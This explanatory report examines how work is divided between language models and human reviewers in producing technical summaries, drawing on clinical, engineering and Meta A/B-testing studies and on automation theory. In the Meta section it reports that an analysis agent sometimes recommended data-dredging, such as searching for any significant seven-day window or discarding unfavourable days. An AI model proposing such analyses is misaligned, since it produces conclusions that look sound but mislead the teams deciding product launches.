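# Human validation of AI-generated technical summaries: how the work is divided and whether the division makes reports more dependable

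## What technical summaries get wrong and what validation means

A technical summary condenses specialist sources, such as patient records, research papers, system logs or test data, for someone who will act on the information. Many organisations now give the sources to a large language model, a program trained on very large collections of text to produce new text, and have a specialist check the result. In this report, the draft is the model's text before anyone has checked it, and the reviewer is the person who checks it and may change, reject or approve it. Much of the evidence on this practice comes from medicine, where researchers have measured the review of drafts most often.

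### From patient notes to a signed summary

When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary that gives whoever takes over the care the diagnoses, treatment and follow-up plan. At the University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands, a language model can draft the part called the hospital course, which recounts the stay. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic, which makes the hospital's electronic record system, built the tool on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

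Epic's software first collects the patient's main problem, the problem list, coded events and certain types of clinical note, and sorts them by date. Laboratory results, scans and vital signs reach the model only if a clinician mentioned them in a note. The model then extracts facts from this material and drafts a short account in Dutch. Epic wrote the prompt to favour clinically relevant events over routine detail and to discourage inferences that the notes do not support.

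In routine use, the physician sees the draft inside the patient's record and has to review and edit it. To check the draft, the physician compares it with the notes. The physician can also add context missing from the notes, such as a worry about how the patient will cope at home. The physician then decides whether the text will serve the next doctor, and the edited version becomes final.

In validation, a reviewer checks a draft against its sources and its purpose, then decides whether anyone may use it. A draft that matches its sources may still not serve its purpose. For example, a discharge summary is unfit to send if the family doctor cannot find the follow-up plan in it, even if every sentence is true.

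The Groningen arrangement is a simple role division, which assigns each step or case to a person or a model before work starts. A physician who opens a chatbot whenever it seems handy has no role division, even if the physician and the chatbot end up doing the same work as they would under one. Some organisations add a stage gate, a point where work stops until a person approves the work so far. For example, a reviewer might approve the list of extracted facts before the model writes any prose. Others divide the work by case using confidence-based routing, in which they accept the model's answer where its confidence is high and send the rest to people.

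### The kinds of error

An unsupported statement, which computer scientists usually call a hallucination, is one that the sources do not back up. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. They built a drafting tool on Meta's small Llama 3 model at a hospital in Seoul, and one of its drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied.

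A wrong number is also an unsupported statement, but it deserves its own name because it looks exactly like a right one. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger, Follmann and colleagues, 2025), a model drafted 25 German summaries, and a third of them gave the wrong age for the patient. The model had to calculate the age from the dates of birth and discharge. Ganzinger and colleagues proposed calculating it beforehand and giving the model the result.

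A summary can report a finding correctly but overstate its certainty. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) included rules against this in the prompts for its experiment. When summarizing research papers, a model must not change "may be associated with" to "causes". When summarizing European Union law, it must distinguish between what a text requires ("shall"), permits ("may") and recommends ("should"). In medicine, overstated certainty can do harm. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning and found errors with high potential for harm in 3.1% of DeepSeek's records, 2% of ChatGPT's and 0.8% of the physicians' own. The paper suggests that firm recommendations in uncertain cases may be one cause, but it did not test this.

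An omission is a fact that the reader needs, that the sources contain and that the draft lacks.

Newer models still make such errors on technical text. Liu and colleagues gave five leading models of early 2026 their own unpublished paper and asked each for an abstract. They found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. Claude Opus 4.6 reported eight linguistic measures, but the paper has seven. Qwen3.5 gave a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one fact-checking method, although the paper gives no separate range for it. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as the closest to human writers. None of these errors looks odd, so a reviewer has to check the paper to catch them.

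Going back to the source can also show that the draft was partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that models which grade their own summaries mainly inflate the scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues marked this as an error because they had written that the effect was in coherence and conciseness. But in their results table, self-grading narrowed the human lead on faithfulness by an average of 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.08 for coherence, 0.07 for conciseness and 0.06 for informativeness. Gemini was right about faithfulness and wrong about informativeness, but a reviewer who read only the paper's prose would have marked both as wrong.

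### Why omissions are harder to spot

A reviewer can find a false statement by checking each claim in the draft against the source, so the number of checks depends on the draft's length. To find an omission, the reviewer must know what the source contains, decide which parts the reader needs, and notice that one is missing. The Groningen drafts averaged 124 words, while the notes behind a single draft could cover a whole hospital stay.

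Mehri and colleagues had eight clinicians rate 292 of these drafts before anyone had edited them. Two clinicians scored each draft alongside the physician's own summary of the same case, without knowing which was which. The drafts matched the physicians' summaries on correctness but were less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians' summaries. Twenty drafts scored 2 or lower for completeness; ten of those had gaps in the clinical course and nine in the management plan. The clinicians noted no invented facts, but they worked without the full patient record and could have missed a plausible invention that did not contradict the physician's summary.

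There is little direct evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often than false statements. Song and colleagues audited 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invention, the splint and dressing. Six physicians edited the draft with the invention, and all but the least experienced deleted it. For the omissions, Song and colleagues looked at 36 notes that the same physicians had written by hand, and 21 lacked the same item. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that the missing items mattered little. It could also mean that physicians in a hurry overlook the same items that the model omits, in which case they would not add them when reviewing a draft.

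### How review itself can fail

The detection rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer finds; experimenters measure it by planting known errors in drafts. Residual error is what remains in the report after review, including any error the reviewer introduced. If a draft has *E* errors, the reviewer finds and fixes a share *d* of them, and the reviewer adds *n* new ones, then

residual error = (1 − *d*) × *E* + *n*.

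The formula is simple, but it shows why a better draft need not give a better report. Suppose a draft has four errors and an alert reviewer fixes three, leaving one. A newer model then produces a draft with two errors, the reviewer has learned to trust it and finds neither, and two remain. (The figures are invented.)

One cause of such a drop is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. The visible result is over-reliance, or following the model when it is wrong. The physician who left the splint in the note over-relied on the draft, though haste would explain the error equally well. Under-reliance is ignoring the model when it is right, as when a reviewer deletes a correct finding because it came from a machine.

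### How good drafts are in 2026

The need for review depends on how many errors the draft contains, and two studies from June 2026 reached different conclusions about how models compare with human writers. Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, research papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws. Three crowd workers rated each set of summaries without knowing who had written them. The workers had first passed a test that compared their scores with experts' scores. The human summary ranked above the model's in 66 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. Human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence.

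Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, found nearly the reverse. They had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, including chat messages, medical consultations and council meetings. They measured completeness, the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary contained, and faithfulness, the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supported. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 81.7% on completeness and 96.4% on faithfulness. The human summaries that came with the conversations scored 39.1% and 81.6%.

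Progress in the models cannot explain the conflict, because the newer models are the ones that lost to people. Differences between the human summaries explain more of it. In Zhou and colleagues' collection, the human summaries of broadcast interviews run to about two sentences, while the average interview has 15 key facts. Two sentences can't hold that many facts, so the completeness score of 17.7% mostly reflects how short the summaries had to be. For medical consultations, where the human summaries are much longer, completeness rises to 81.8%, against 91.2% for GPT-5. The human writers in the other study include editors who condensed whole story arcs and the staff who write the official summaries of European laws.

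Zhou and colleagues had a model, Gemini 3 Pro, pick the key facts for scoring the summaries. People judged only the candidate facts that Gemini had rejected on a second look, and they never added a fact that it had missed. If models share a view of what is important, this method favours their summaries. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did the scoring, and Zhou and colleagues tested its agreement with people on 120 summaries, all written by models.

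The two teams also treated outside knowledge differently. Liu and colleagues' automated fact-checkers accepted a claim if either the source or the web supported it. When the team allowed only the source as evidence, people still led by about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on four of the five collections. On news reports about research papers, people scored 0.69 and the models 0.74, because science writers add true background that the paper does not contain. Zhou and colleagues checked against the conversation alone, so they may have counted true background as error in their figure of 81.6%. An expert who adds context while validating a draft writes the kind of sentence that a source-only check marks as unsupported.

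One weakness in Liu and colleagues' result is that crowd workers probably did not check every claim against the novels, some of which may run past 100,000 characters. But when the team commissioned 120 new human summaries, which no model could have seen in training, human summaries' lead over AI summaries on informativeness and faithfulness grew. For research papers, the human lead on informativeness, as scored by model judges, also grew with source length, from 0.18 points in the shortest third to 0.54 in the longest.

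Current models probably cover more than a brief human summary does but still fall short of a careful one, especially on long sources. In Zhou and colleagues' collection, the summaries averaged about 22 separate facts and the conversations about 15 key facts. At GPT-5's rates, a reviewer could expect such a summary to contain roughly one unsupported statement, or slightly fewer, and to omit almost three key facts. A version of Qwen3 that reasons step by step before it answers covered more key facts than the version that does not (68.9% against 59.8%), but it was less faithful to the source (93.9% against 95.3%). An organisation that switches to the reasoning version to reduce omissions may therefore give its reviewers more false statements to find.

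### Whether dividing the work helps

People and models also seem to make different mistakes. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), reviewers who did not know the source of each summary rated a model's one-line summaries as more accurate and complete than physicians', but felt that the physicians' summaries conveyed more nuance about the patient's situation. Such differences raise the hope of complementarity, where a person and a model together do better than either alone.

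Hospitals already have clinicians review AI-generated drafts in the hope of making reports more dependable. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, notes that the field considers this review essential, though its effect on time and quality remains unknown. It is also unclear outside medicine whether reports become more dependable, with fewer remaining errors and omissions, when the model does the routine analysis (finding, extracting, drafting) and the expert supplies the judgement (context, meaning, fitness for use). To find out, researchers have to compare this division of work with the expert alone, the model alone, and the same expert and model working without fixed roles. A good report from a reviewed draft is not enough evidence, because the expert might have written one just as good without the model.

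## The theory of dividing work between people and models

Long before language models existed, engineers had to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines, a problem they call function allocation. The theory grew out of work on air traffic control, aircraft cockpits and industrial plants. It includes the original case for giving routine work to a machine and judgement to a person, and an early warning about what happens to someone whose only job is to check the machine.

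### What people and machines do better

The classic list comes from ten psychologists who advised a United States government board on air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the day:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
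| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning (drawing general principles from data) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

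An organisation that gives extraction and drafting to a model and interpretation to an expert is applying the same idea.

Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and several entries in their list don't fit language models. The list gives improvisation and long-term memory to people, but a model can improvise a paragraph and draw on far more text than any person remembers. The list gives computation to machines, but a model can fail at it, as the wrong ages in the German discharge summaries showed. The list also assumes that machines do routine work uniformly, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. An organisation therefore has to compare its own model with its own reviewers on each task, rather than copy the list, and repeat the comparison when the model changes.

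The 1951 report also considered how much of the work a controller should keep. Controllers might watch an automatic system and take over when it failed. They might perform only the critical functions, such as planning and decision-making, while machines did the rest. Or they might stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them. A physician who receives a finished draft has a role close to watching, while one who chooses the facts before the model writes performs a critical function.

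Fitts and colleagues advised against having people monitor machines. They argued that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and that a controller who has not been following the air traffic cannot make good decisions in an emergency. They wanted people to do active, interesting tasks while machines checked their work, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same space. For a technical summary, the equivalent would be software that compares every number in the expert's text with the source. Their evidence was thin, however. They acknowledged that people already monitored electrical substations, and they listed the claim that people monitor poorly among the hypotheses that still needed testing.

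### Levels of automation

A person and a machine can share a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can set a different level of automation for each. At the Groningen hospital, automation is high for acquiring and analysing information and low for the decision, which the physician makes.

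Several scales describe the levels between no automation and full automation. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises one that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. Its lowest level above no automation is decision support, in which the system suggests and the person decides and acts. For example, a model might suggest facts for a summary that a physician writes. At the next level, which Endsley and Kiris called consensual AI, the system decides and acts once the person agrees, as when a draft waits for a physician's approval. Under monitored AI, the system goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. For example, a hospital might send out each draft after an hour unless a physician stopped it.

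These last two hospitals could both truthfully say that a physician oversees every summary. But when the physician is too busy to look, consensual AI holds the draft, while monitored AI sends it out.

A level of automation describes how work is divided but doesn't show how well the division will work. In an exchange with David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argued that such systems behave in emergent and essentially unpredictable ways, and they preferred to build design principles from evidence about the systems themselves. If they are right, an organisation can use scales of automation to state its protocol precisely, but it still has to test the protocol on its own documents.

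### What automation leaves for the person

Parasuraman and colleagues noted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described this change in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and cockpits where a computer controls the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets the hard tasks and loses the easy ones, which had provided practice and up-to-date knowledge of the process.

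The operator also has to monitor the computer, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where very little happened. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a reviewer can sign off a draft without noticing what it says.

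Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching must act in an emergency without that knowledge. Physicians may have a similar problem with summaries. They learn a case by reading the notes to write one, but may open a finished draft without having read the notes, which leaves them little chance of noticing a missing fact.

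Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge wrote that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, experience that later operators would not have. If junior doctors only edit drafts, they may likewise never learn to write a summary from the notes.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. She called the operator's task impossible.

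Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to document review. Her operators could not recompute the computer's decisions as fast as it made them, whereas a draft doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can check statements against the source. She concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so her argument applies less to a short draft with its sources at hand than to a summary of a thousand-page record due in ten minutes. The half-hour limit comes from watching displays where little happened, so it is weak evidence of how long someone can read carefully. Her point that automatic systems should fail obviously applies fully, because a language model's false statements usually read as smoothly as its true ones.

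Bainbridge reported research showing that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise they face the same problems as a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. But she and several other writers objected to assigning tasks solely by whether the person or the computer does them better, because this ignores how the two will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated.

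Dividing work between people and computers can also create extra work. Bainbridge described a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. An expert who reads every source to validate a draft may be in the same position.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a draft has *N* statements and a share *e* of them are wrong. At a detection rate of *d*, *Ne*(1 − *d*) errors survive the review. The reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the correct statements, for instance by misreading the source and changing a correct dose, which adds *N*(1 − *e*)*f* new errors. So

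residual error = *N*[*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Without review, the report would contain *Ne* errors. Review therefore reduces the number only if the reviewer corrects more errors than he or she adds:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

The invented figures below show how this can go wrong. Both drafts have 100 statements, and in each the reviewer introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones. The newer model makes fewer errors, but the reviewer has become less watchful and catches only 30% of them, down from 60% with the older model.

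| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 8 | 2 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Errors in the report | 4.12 | 2.38 |

After review, the newer model's report is still better, with about 2.4 errors instead of 4.1. But its draft had only 2 errors before review, so the review made it slightly worse. To avoid adding errors overall, the reviewer would have to find at least 49% of the errors in the newer model's draft, compared with 11.5% in the older model's.

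A reviewer reduces errors only if the draft's error share is above *f*/(*d* + *f*). This threshold is about 1.6% for the alert reviewer in the example and about 3.2% for the less watchful one. A good model's drafts can have an error share below either figure. Using a good model may also lower *d*. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time.

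The formula gives every error the same weight, though a wrong dose matters more than a wrong ward number. With the newer model, the reviewer corrects 0.6 errors and introduces 0.98 new ones. Review would still do more good than harm if the corrected errors were, on average, at least 1.7 times as serious as the new ones.

Omissions need a separate count, because a missing fact is not one of the *N* statements. A reviewer may find few false statements but restore several missing facts, or delete a true sentence that the reader needed. The formula also leaves out useful context that the reviewer adds. A hospital that judged its physicians only by *d* and *f* would miss the value of one who adds that a patient has nobody at home to help with the injections. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a related criticism of safety engineering, arguing that it tends to treat variation in how people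 work as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of the field's solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

### Why a second check may add little

If one reviewer leaves too many errors, an organisation might add a second. The older model's draft has eight errors, so a first reviewer who finds 60% of them leaves 3.2. A second reviewer with the same detection rate, whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, finds 60% of those and leaves about 1.3. But if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, 3.2 still remain.

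Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 40% and *ρ* at 0.5, both miss 28% of the errors, which leaves 2.24 of the original eight. The second reviewer has removed 0.96 errors. By spoiling 1% of the correct statements, the same reviewer adds about 0.96 new ones, and the second check achieves nothing. (This leaves out any of the first reviewer's slips that the second might correct.)

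Reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors. Suppose 60% of a draft's errors are obvious and the rest look plausible. Two reviewers will both find the obvious ones and miss the others. People and models can also miss the same things, which may be why many of the handwritten notes in Seoul lacked the same items as the model's drafts. A model that checks its own draft may repeat the misreading that caused the error.

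A second check is more useful if it tends to miss different errors from the first. A program that compares every number with the source will miss a misleading sentence, but it won't skip a figure through fatigue or because the figure looks plausible. A specialist may overlook a wrong figure but notice that the sentence is misleading. Two reviewers can also divide the task, with one checking the draft against the notes and the other searching the notes for anything the draft left out.

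### Learning to defer

An expert who reviews every case has less attention for each one. The system can instead pass only some cases to the expert. In confidence-based routing, it passes on those where its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In learning to defer, it learns from past cases to predict when the expert is likely to do better than it would.

Let *a* be the chance that the model gets a case wrong, *h* the chance that the expert does, and *c* the cost of the expert's time, measured on the same scale as the errors. The system should hand over the case if

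*a* − *h* > *c*.

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of misreading a badly scanned page, the expert has a 70% chance, and the expert's time costs nothing. A confidence threshold would send the page to the expert because the model's confidence is low. A system that had learned the expert's limits would leave the page with the model or request a better scan.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, applied confidence-based routing to checking facts in AI-generated sentences. They ran their model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable answers that gave the most common verdict. According to them, routing improved accuracy because the confidence measure tracked the model's accuracy fairly well and because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the sentences where the model was unsure. Handing those sentences to people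 would have gained nothing if people had found them as hard as the model did.

Routing also leaves errors in the cases that nobody reviews. In the invented draft with 100 statements and eight errors, if the system sends the expert 20 statements containing five of the errors, the other three go into the report unreviewed. If the expert still finds 60% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct statements, about 5.2 errors remain in total, compared with 4.1 when the expert reviews everything. But the expert may work more carefully with only 20 statements to check. Routing leaves fewer errors than full review if the expert finds more than about 81% of the errors in those 20.

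The standard methods assume that the expert's accuracy stays fixed. Jain and colleagues criticise this assumption because people's performance changes over time and the routing system itself can affect it. Bainbridge's argument suggests that routing could reduce accuracy, because an expert who receives only the doubtful cases loses practice on ordinary ones and may forget what they look like.

Routing is also weak at catching omissions in summaries. A system that scores each sentence of a draft can send doubtful claims to the expert, but it scores only what the model wrote, so an omission will go unnoticed unless something else compares the draft with the source.

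### Where analysis ends and judgement begins

The main objection to dividing the work into routine analysis and expert judgement is that the two overlap, because choosing which facts matter is already a judgement. Epic's prompt for the Groningen tool favoured clinically relevant events, but relevance depends on what the next doctor will have to decide. A note that an elderly patient stumbled on the way to the bathroom may be a minor detail if she is going to a nursing home, but it is important if she lives alone up three flights of stairs. If the model leaves the stumble out, the physician interprets a draft that already reflects the model's choice of which facts matter.

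The older theory supports this objection. Fitts and colleagues attributed judgement largely to people's ability to recall the right information at the right time. On that view, selecting facts is a large part of judgement, so an organisation cannot use the 1951 list to justify treating selection as routine. The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues raise a similar problem. Condensing the notes counts as analysing information, but leaving out the stumble partly decides whether the patient can safely go home.

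Still, some tasks involve very little judgement. Calculating a patient's age, copying laboratory values and finding every mention of a drug follow rules that an expert can state beforehand. An expert can also decide in advance some of what every summary must include, such as all changes in medication. Such rules work less well for facts that nobody anticipated, such as the stumble on the way to the bathroom, which a preset list would probably miss. Fitts and colleagues thought that systems would need human judgement to the extent that designers could not reduce the work to preset procedures.

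A stage gate can give the decision about these facts back to the expert. The model first lists the facts that might belong in the summary, links each to its source, and stops. The expert keeps some facts, strikes out others and adds any that are missing. The model then writes only from the approved list, and the expert checks the finished text. Some working systems have such gates. The gate gives the expert the active role that Fitts and colleagues recommended. It also makes some omissions easier to prevent, because the expert can see a fact on the list instead of having to notice that it is missing from a paragraph.

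How much the gate helps depends on the length of the list. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a record contains 200 facts and the next doctor needs 15 of them. A finished draft includes 12 of the 15. A list of 60 candidate facts includes 14, so the expert can recover two by reading 60 short items, but can find the last one only in the record. A longer list would miss less, but if it kept growing, the expert would end up reading the whole record again.

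An expert in a hurry may also approve the list without thinking about it, just as Bainbridge's operators could log numbers without noticing them. Experts might avoid this by writing down what the reader will need to know before they look at the model's list. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. A physician could first write down a question such as "Can she manage the stairs?" and, if nothing on the list answers it, look for the answer in the notes.

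## Protocols that assign each step to a person or a model

Readers can judge a protocol by asking who acts first, what the second party sees, who can stop the work and where an error could get through. Most of what is known about the designs below comes from descriptions by the people who built them. These descriptions show that the designs can be built, but not that they make reports more dependable. None of the builders of the report-writing systems below compared their reports with those of an expert working alone.

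### The model drafts and an expert edits

In the simplest design, used at Groningen, the model drafts the text and the physician then edits and approves it, so all the checking happens at the end. The physician has to look for misread notes, poorly chosen facts and clumsy sentences at the same time, in an otherwise fluent draft. Some developers make checking easier by linking each statement to its source, but the physician still checks only after the model has finished the draft.

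### Stage gates in an engineering system

Stage gates move some of the checking forward. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, describe a system with four gates. It estimates the chance that part of a structure, such as a column or a beam, will fail when its load and strength are uncertain. The intended users are engineers without advanced training in such estimates. A user describes the problem in ordinary language, and the work then proceeds as follows:

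1. A model turns the description into a list of uncertain quantities and a formula for failure. If it finds something missing or ambiguous, the system stops and asks the user (first gate).
2. A second model recommends a quick approximation, plain simulation with random samples, or advanced simulation for rare failures. The user accepts or switches (second gate).
3. If the choice is advanced simulation, the user picks a specific method (third gate).
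4. A model writes the code, ordinary software runs it, and another model explains the result. After a quick approximation, the system offers one more refined calculation (fourth gate).

At any gate the user can ask a question, and the system answers it before returning to the decision. In one example, the user describes a slender steel column and the load on it. The model recommends the quick approximation, the user accepts, and the software calculates a failure probability of about 1 in 258. A model then writes that this reliability is moderate and below the target in a European standard.

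An error can pass each of these gates. The first gate stops the work only if the model detects a problem. If the model records a standard deviation of 10,000 as 1,000, the list looks complete and the work continues. The user could find the mistake in a side panel that displays the intermediate results, but the system doesn't require the user to look. If the user had to approve the whole list, as with the fact list described earlier, the system would at least stop at that point.

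The second gate depends on what the user knows. For a bridge girder, the model recommended the quick approximation, which gave a failure probability of 0.12%. The reference simulation gave 2.3%, about 19 times as high. The software calculated correctly, but the method was unsuitable. An expert might have switched to simulation at the gate, but the system is meant for people who may not know when to switch. They can ask for an explanation, but it comes from the same system that made the recommendation.

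The user reads the written interpretation, the part that most resembles a technical summary, but never has to approve it. The system does not look up the standard, so the model compares the result with a target drawn from preset values and its own judgement.

Jeon and colleagues tested the system on 20 problems, using two small versions of Google's Gemma 4 model. The system's median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when the larger Gemma model answered without running code. The system's error exceeded 50% on two problems, compared with 12 for the model alone. These results support calculating with code, but they don't show that the gates help, because no expert intervened and nobody used the fourth gate.

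In a separate test on the same problems, the model that recommends a type of calculation matched the reference choice in 13 of 20 cases. Some mismatches only waste computing time, but Jeon and colleagues still counted just 14 of the 20 choices as acceptable. A user who always clicked "accept" would have approved a poor method in the other six cases.

### Letting only code produce the numbers

A protocol can also limit what the model may produce. In the engineering system, the failure probability always comes from the software that runs the code. Meta applies the same rule to its A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a language model that can operate other software) that chooses which analyses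 to run and in what order. Code computes every number the agent reports.

Suppose a team asks for a report every morning on how its experiment is doing, with a warning about anything unusual. The model first looks up which days have data, then requests the results for those days. The software rejects dates outside the experiment. The model must also retrieve the results of standard checks on the experiment's health. It then fills in a template. The software blocks the report if a section is empty or if a table or figure doesn't link to the output of an analysis tool, and the model must then fix it. The team reads the finished report and decides whether to launch the product.

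Here the software can stop a report, but people decide whether to launch. The template keeps a report from losing a whole section unnoticed. A section can still omit facts the team needs, and the sentence under a table can still describe the table incorrectly.

The model can also choose the wrong analysis. Its instructions come in 97 units that Daley and colleagues call skills, which it loads as needed. If it fails to load the relevant one, no error message appears.

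A more serious problem arises when users want a particular answer. Some experimenters asked the agent to find any seven-day period with a statistically significant result, or to find a reason for dropping an unfavourable day. In a number of sessions, the agent itself recommended such techniques. Every number in the resulting report could be correct and the conclusion still worthless. If a product change has no effect and the team tests 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" result is

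1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Analysts' limited time used to limit such searches, but the agent can run another comparison in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for these searches. Daley and colleagues want teams to fix the measures, success criteria and duration before an experiment begins, and to base launch decisions on them. In effect, this requires the expert to supply part of the judgement before the model starts.

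Fetching and analysing results accounted for 45% of recorded requests, checks on the health of experiments for 20% and questions about what a measure means for 15%. The developers had expected more demand for automated decisions. Only 12 of the 97 skills deal with results and analysis, while 52 help establish or restore trust in a result. Experts therefore had to do a great deal of work before a model could take over the routine tasks.

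The rule also has a drawback, since fixed commands prevent some unusual analyses. Daley and colleagues at first let the model write its own code for most requests, but this was slower and caused more errors, so they replaced most of it with fixed commands and kept free coding for special cases. The agent still needs some freedom. Without a skill for the task, it found in ten minutes that one measure counted some data twice, a problem that Daley and colleagues thought would otherwise have gone unresolved for a day.

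The evidence that the template improves reports is limited. For Meta's three most-used types of report, matching sections were more alike across repeated requests with the template than when the model wrote freely. This shows that the template makes reports more consistent, but consistent reports can still be wrong. Daley and colleagues also had the agent answer questions in a forum, where no template applied, and another model judged its answers markedly less correct. They regard this as the clearest evidence for the template, but forum questions may be harder, and the paper gives no figures for the drop.

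### The expert works first and the model checks

Some protocols reverse the order, so the expert reaches a conclusion before seeing the model's output. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, describes software that compares a radiologist's report with findings a program detected in the image. It alerts the radiologist only if the two disagree. The radiologist can then correct the report or dismiss the alert.

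The expert keeps the active role that Fitts and colleagues recommended, and the model can't influence the first reading. Errors still get through if both miss the same finding, or if the software raises so many false alarms that the radiologist starts to ignore it. The expert also saves no time on writing, although saving that time is often why an organisation wanted a model.

Mammography offers some evidence for this order, although it involves images, not summaries. The review describes a study of routine screening in which two people read each mammogram first. If both saw no reason to recall the woman but the AI flagged the image, the case went to an arbitrator. The extra step found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. A third human reader might have found some of them too, so the study doesn't show that a model is a better third reader than a person.

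In the earlier study, the AI could only add a check, but in a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms, it could also replace one. One person read each image, and a second person read it only if the AI disagreed with the first. This avoided up to 87% of second human readings while maintaining screening performance. However, a cancer that both the first reader and the AI overlooked never reached a second person.

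### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argued for role division in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, they proposed three models:

- **AI first:** the AI does the first part of the work, such as collecting the clinical background from a patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
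- **Doctor first:** the radiologist starts the diagnosis, and the AI does complementary work such as writing the report or suggesting follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

The editorial's argument starts from studies in which radiologists with AI assistance did not improve as much as expected. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists both over-rely and under-rely on AI. If the problem arises when two parties judge the same thing and one has to decide whom to believe, giving them separate tasks should remove it. According to the editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*, a defined division of labour "might provide more reliable results".

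That reasoning fits case allocation best, and Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol favoured this approach. In one version, the AI rules out normal cases. In others, the reader depends on the patient's risk or the complexity of the case. When the AI handles a case entirely, no radiologist has to decide whether to believe it.

However, nobody catches the AI's mistakes in the cases it handles alone. In an invented example, an AI clears 600 of 1,000 chest X-rays as normal, but two of the 600 show disease. The radiologist never sees those two. If someone read a random sample of 60 cleared images, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them. A hospital that allocates cases this way therefore needs to check large samples or find out what later happened to the patients.

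In both sequential models, one party must still decide at the hand-off whether to trust the other. In the AI-first model, a radiologist who reads a summary of the patient's history may not know that it leaves out an earlier cancer. The editorial attributes the same over-reliance to shared work. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves thought that AI-first systems would need to handle context much better before hospitals could use them widely. Models have improved since July 2025, so hospitals would have to test how well they handle context again.

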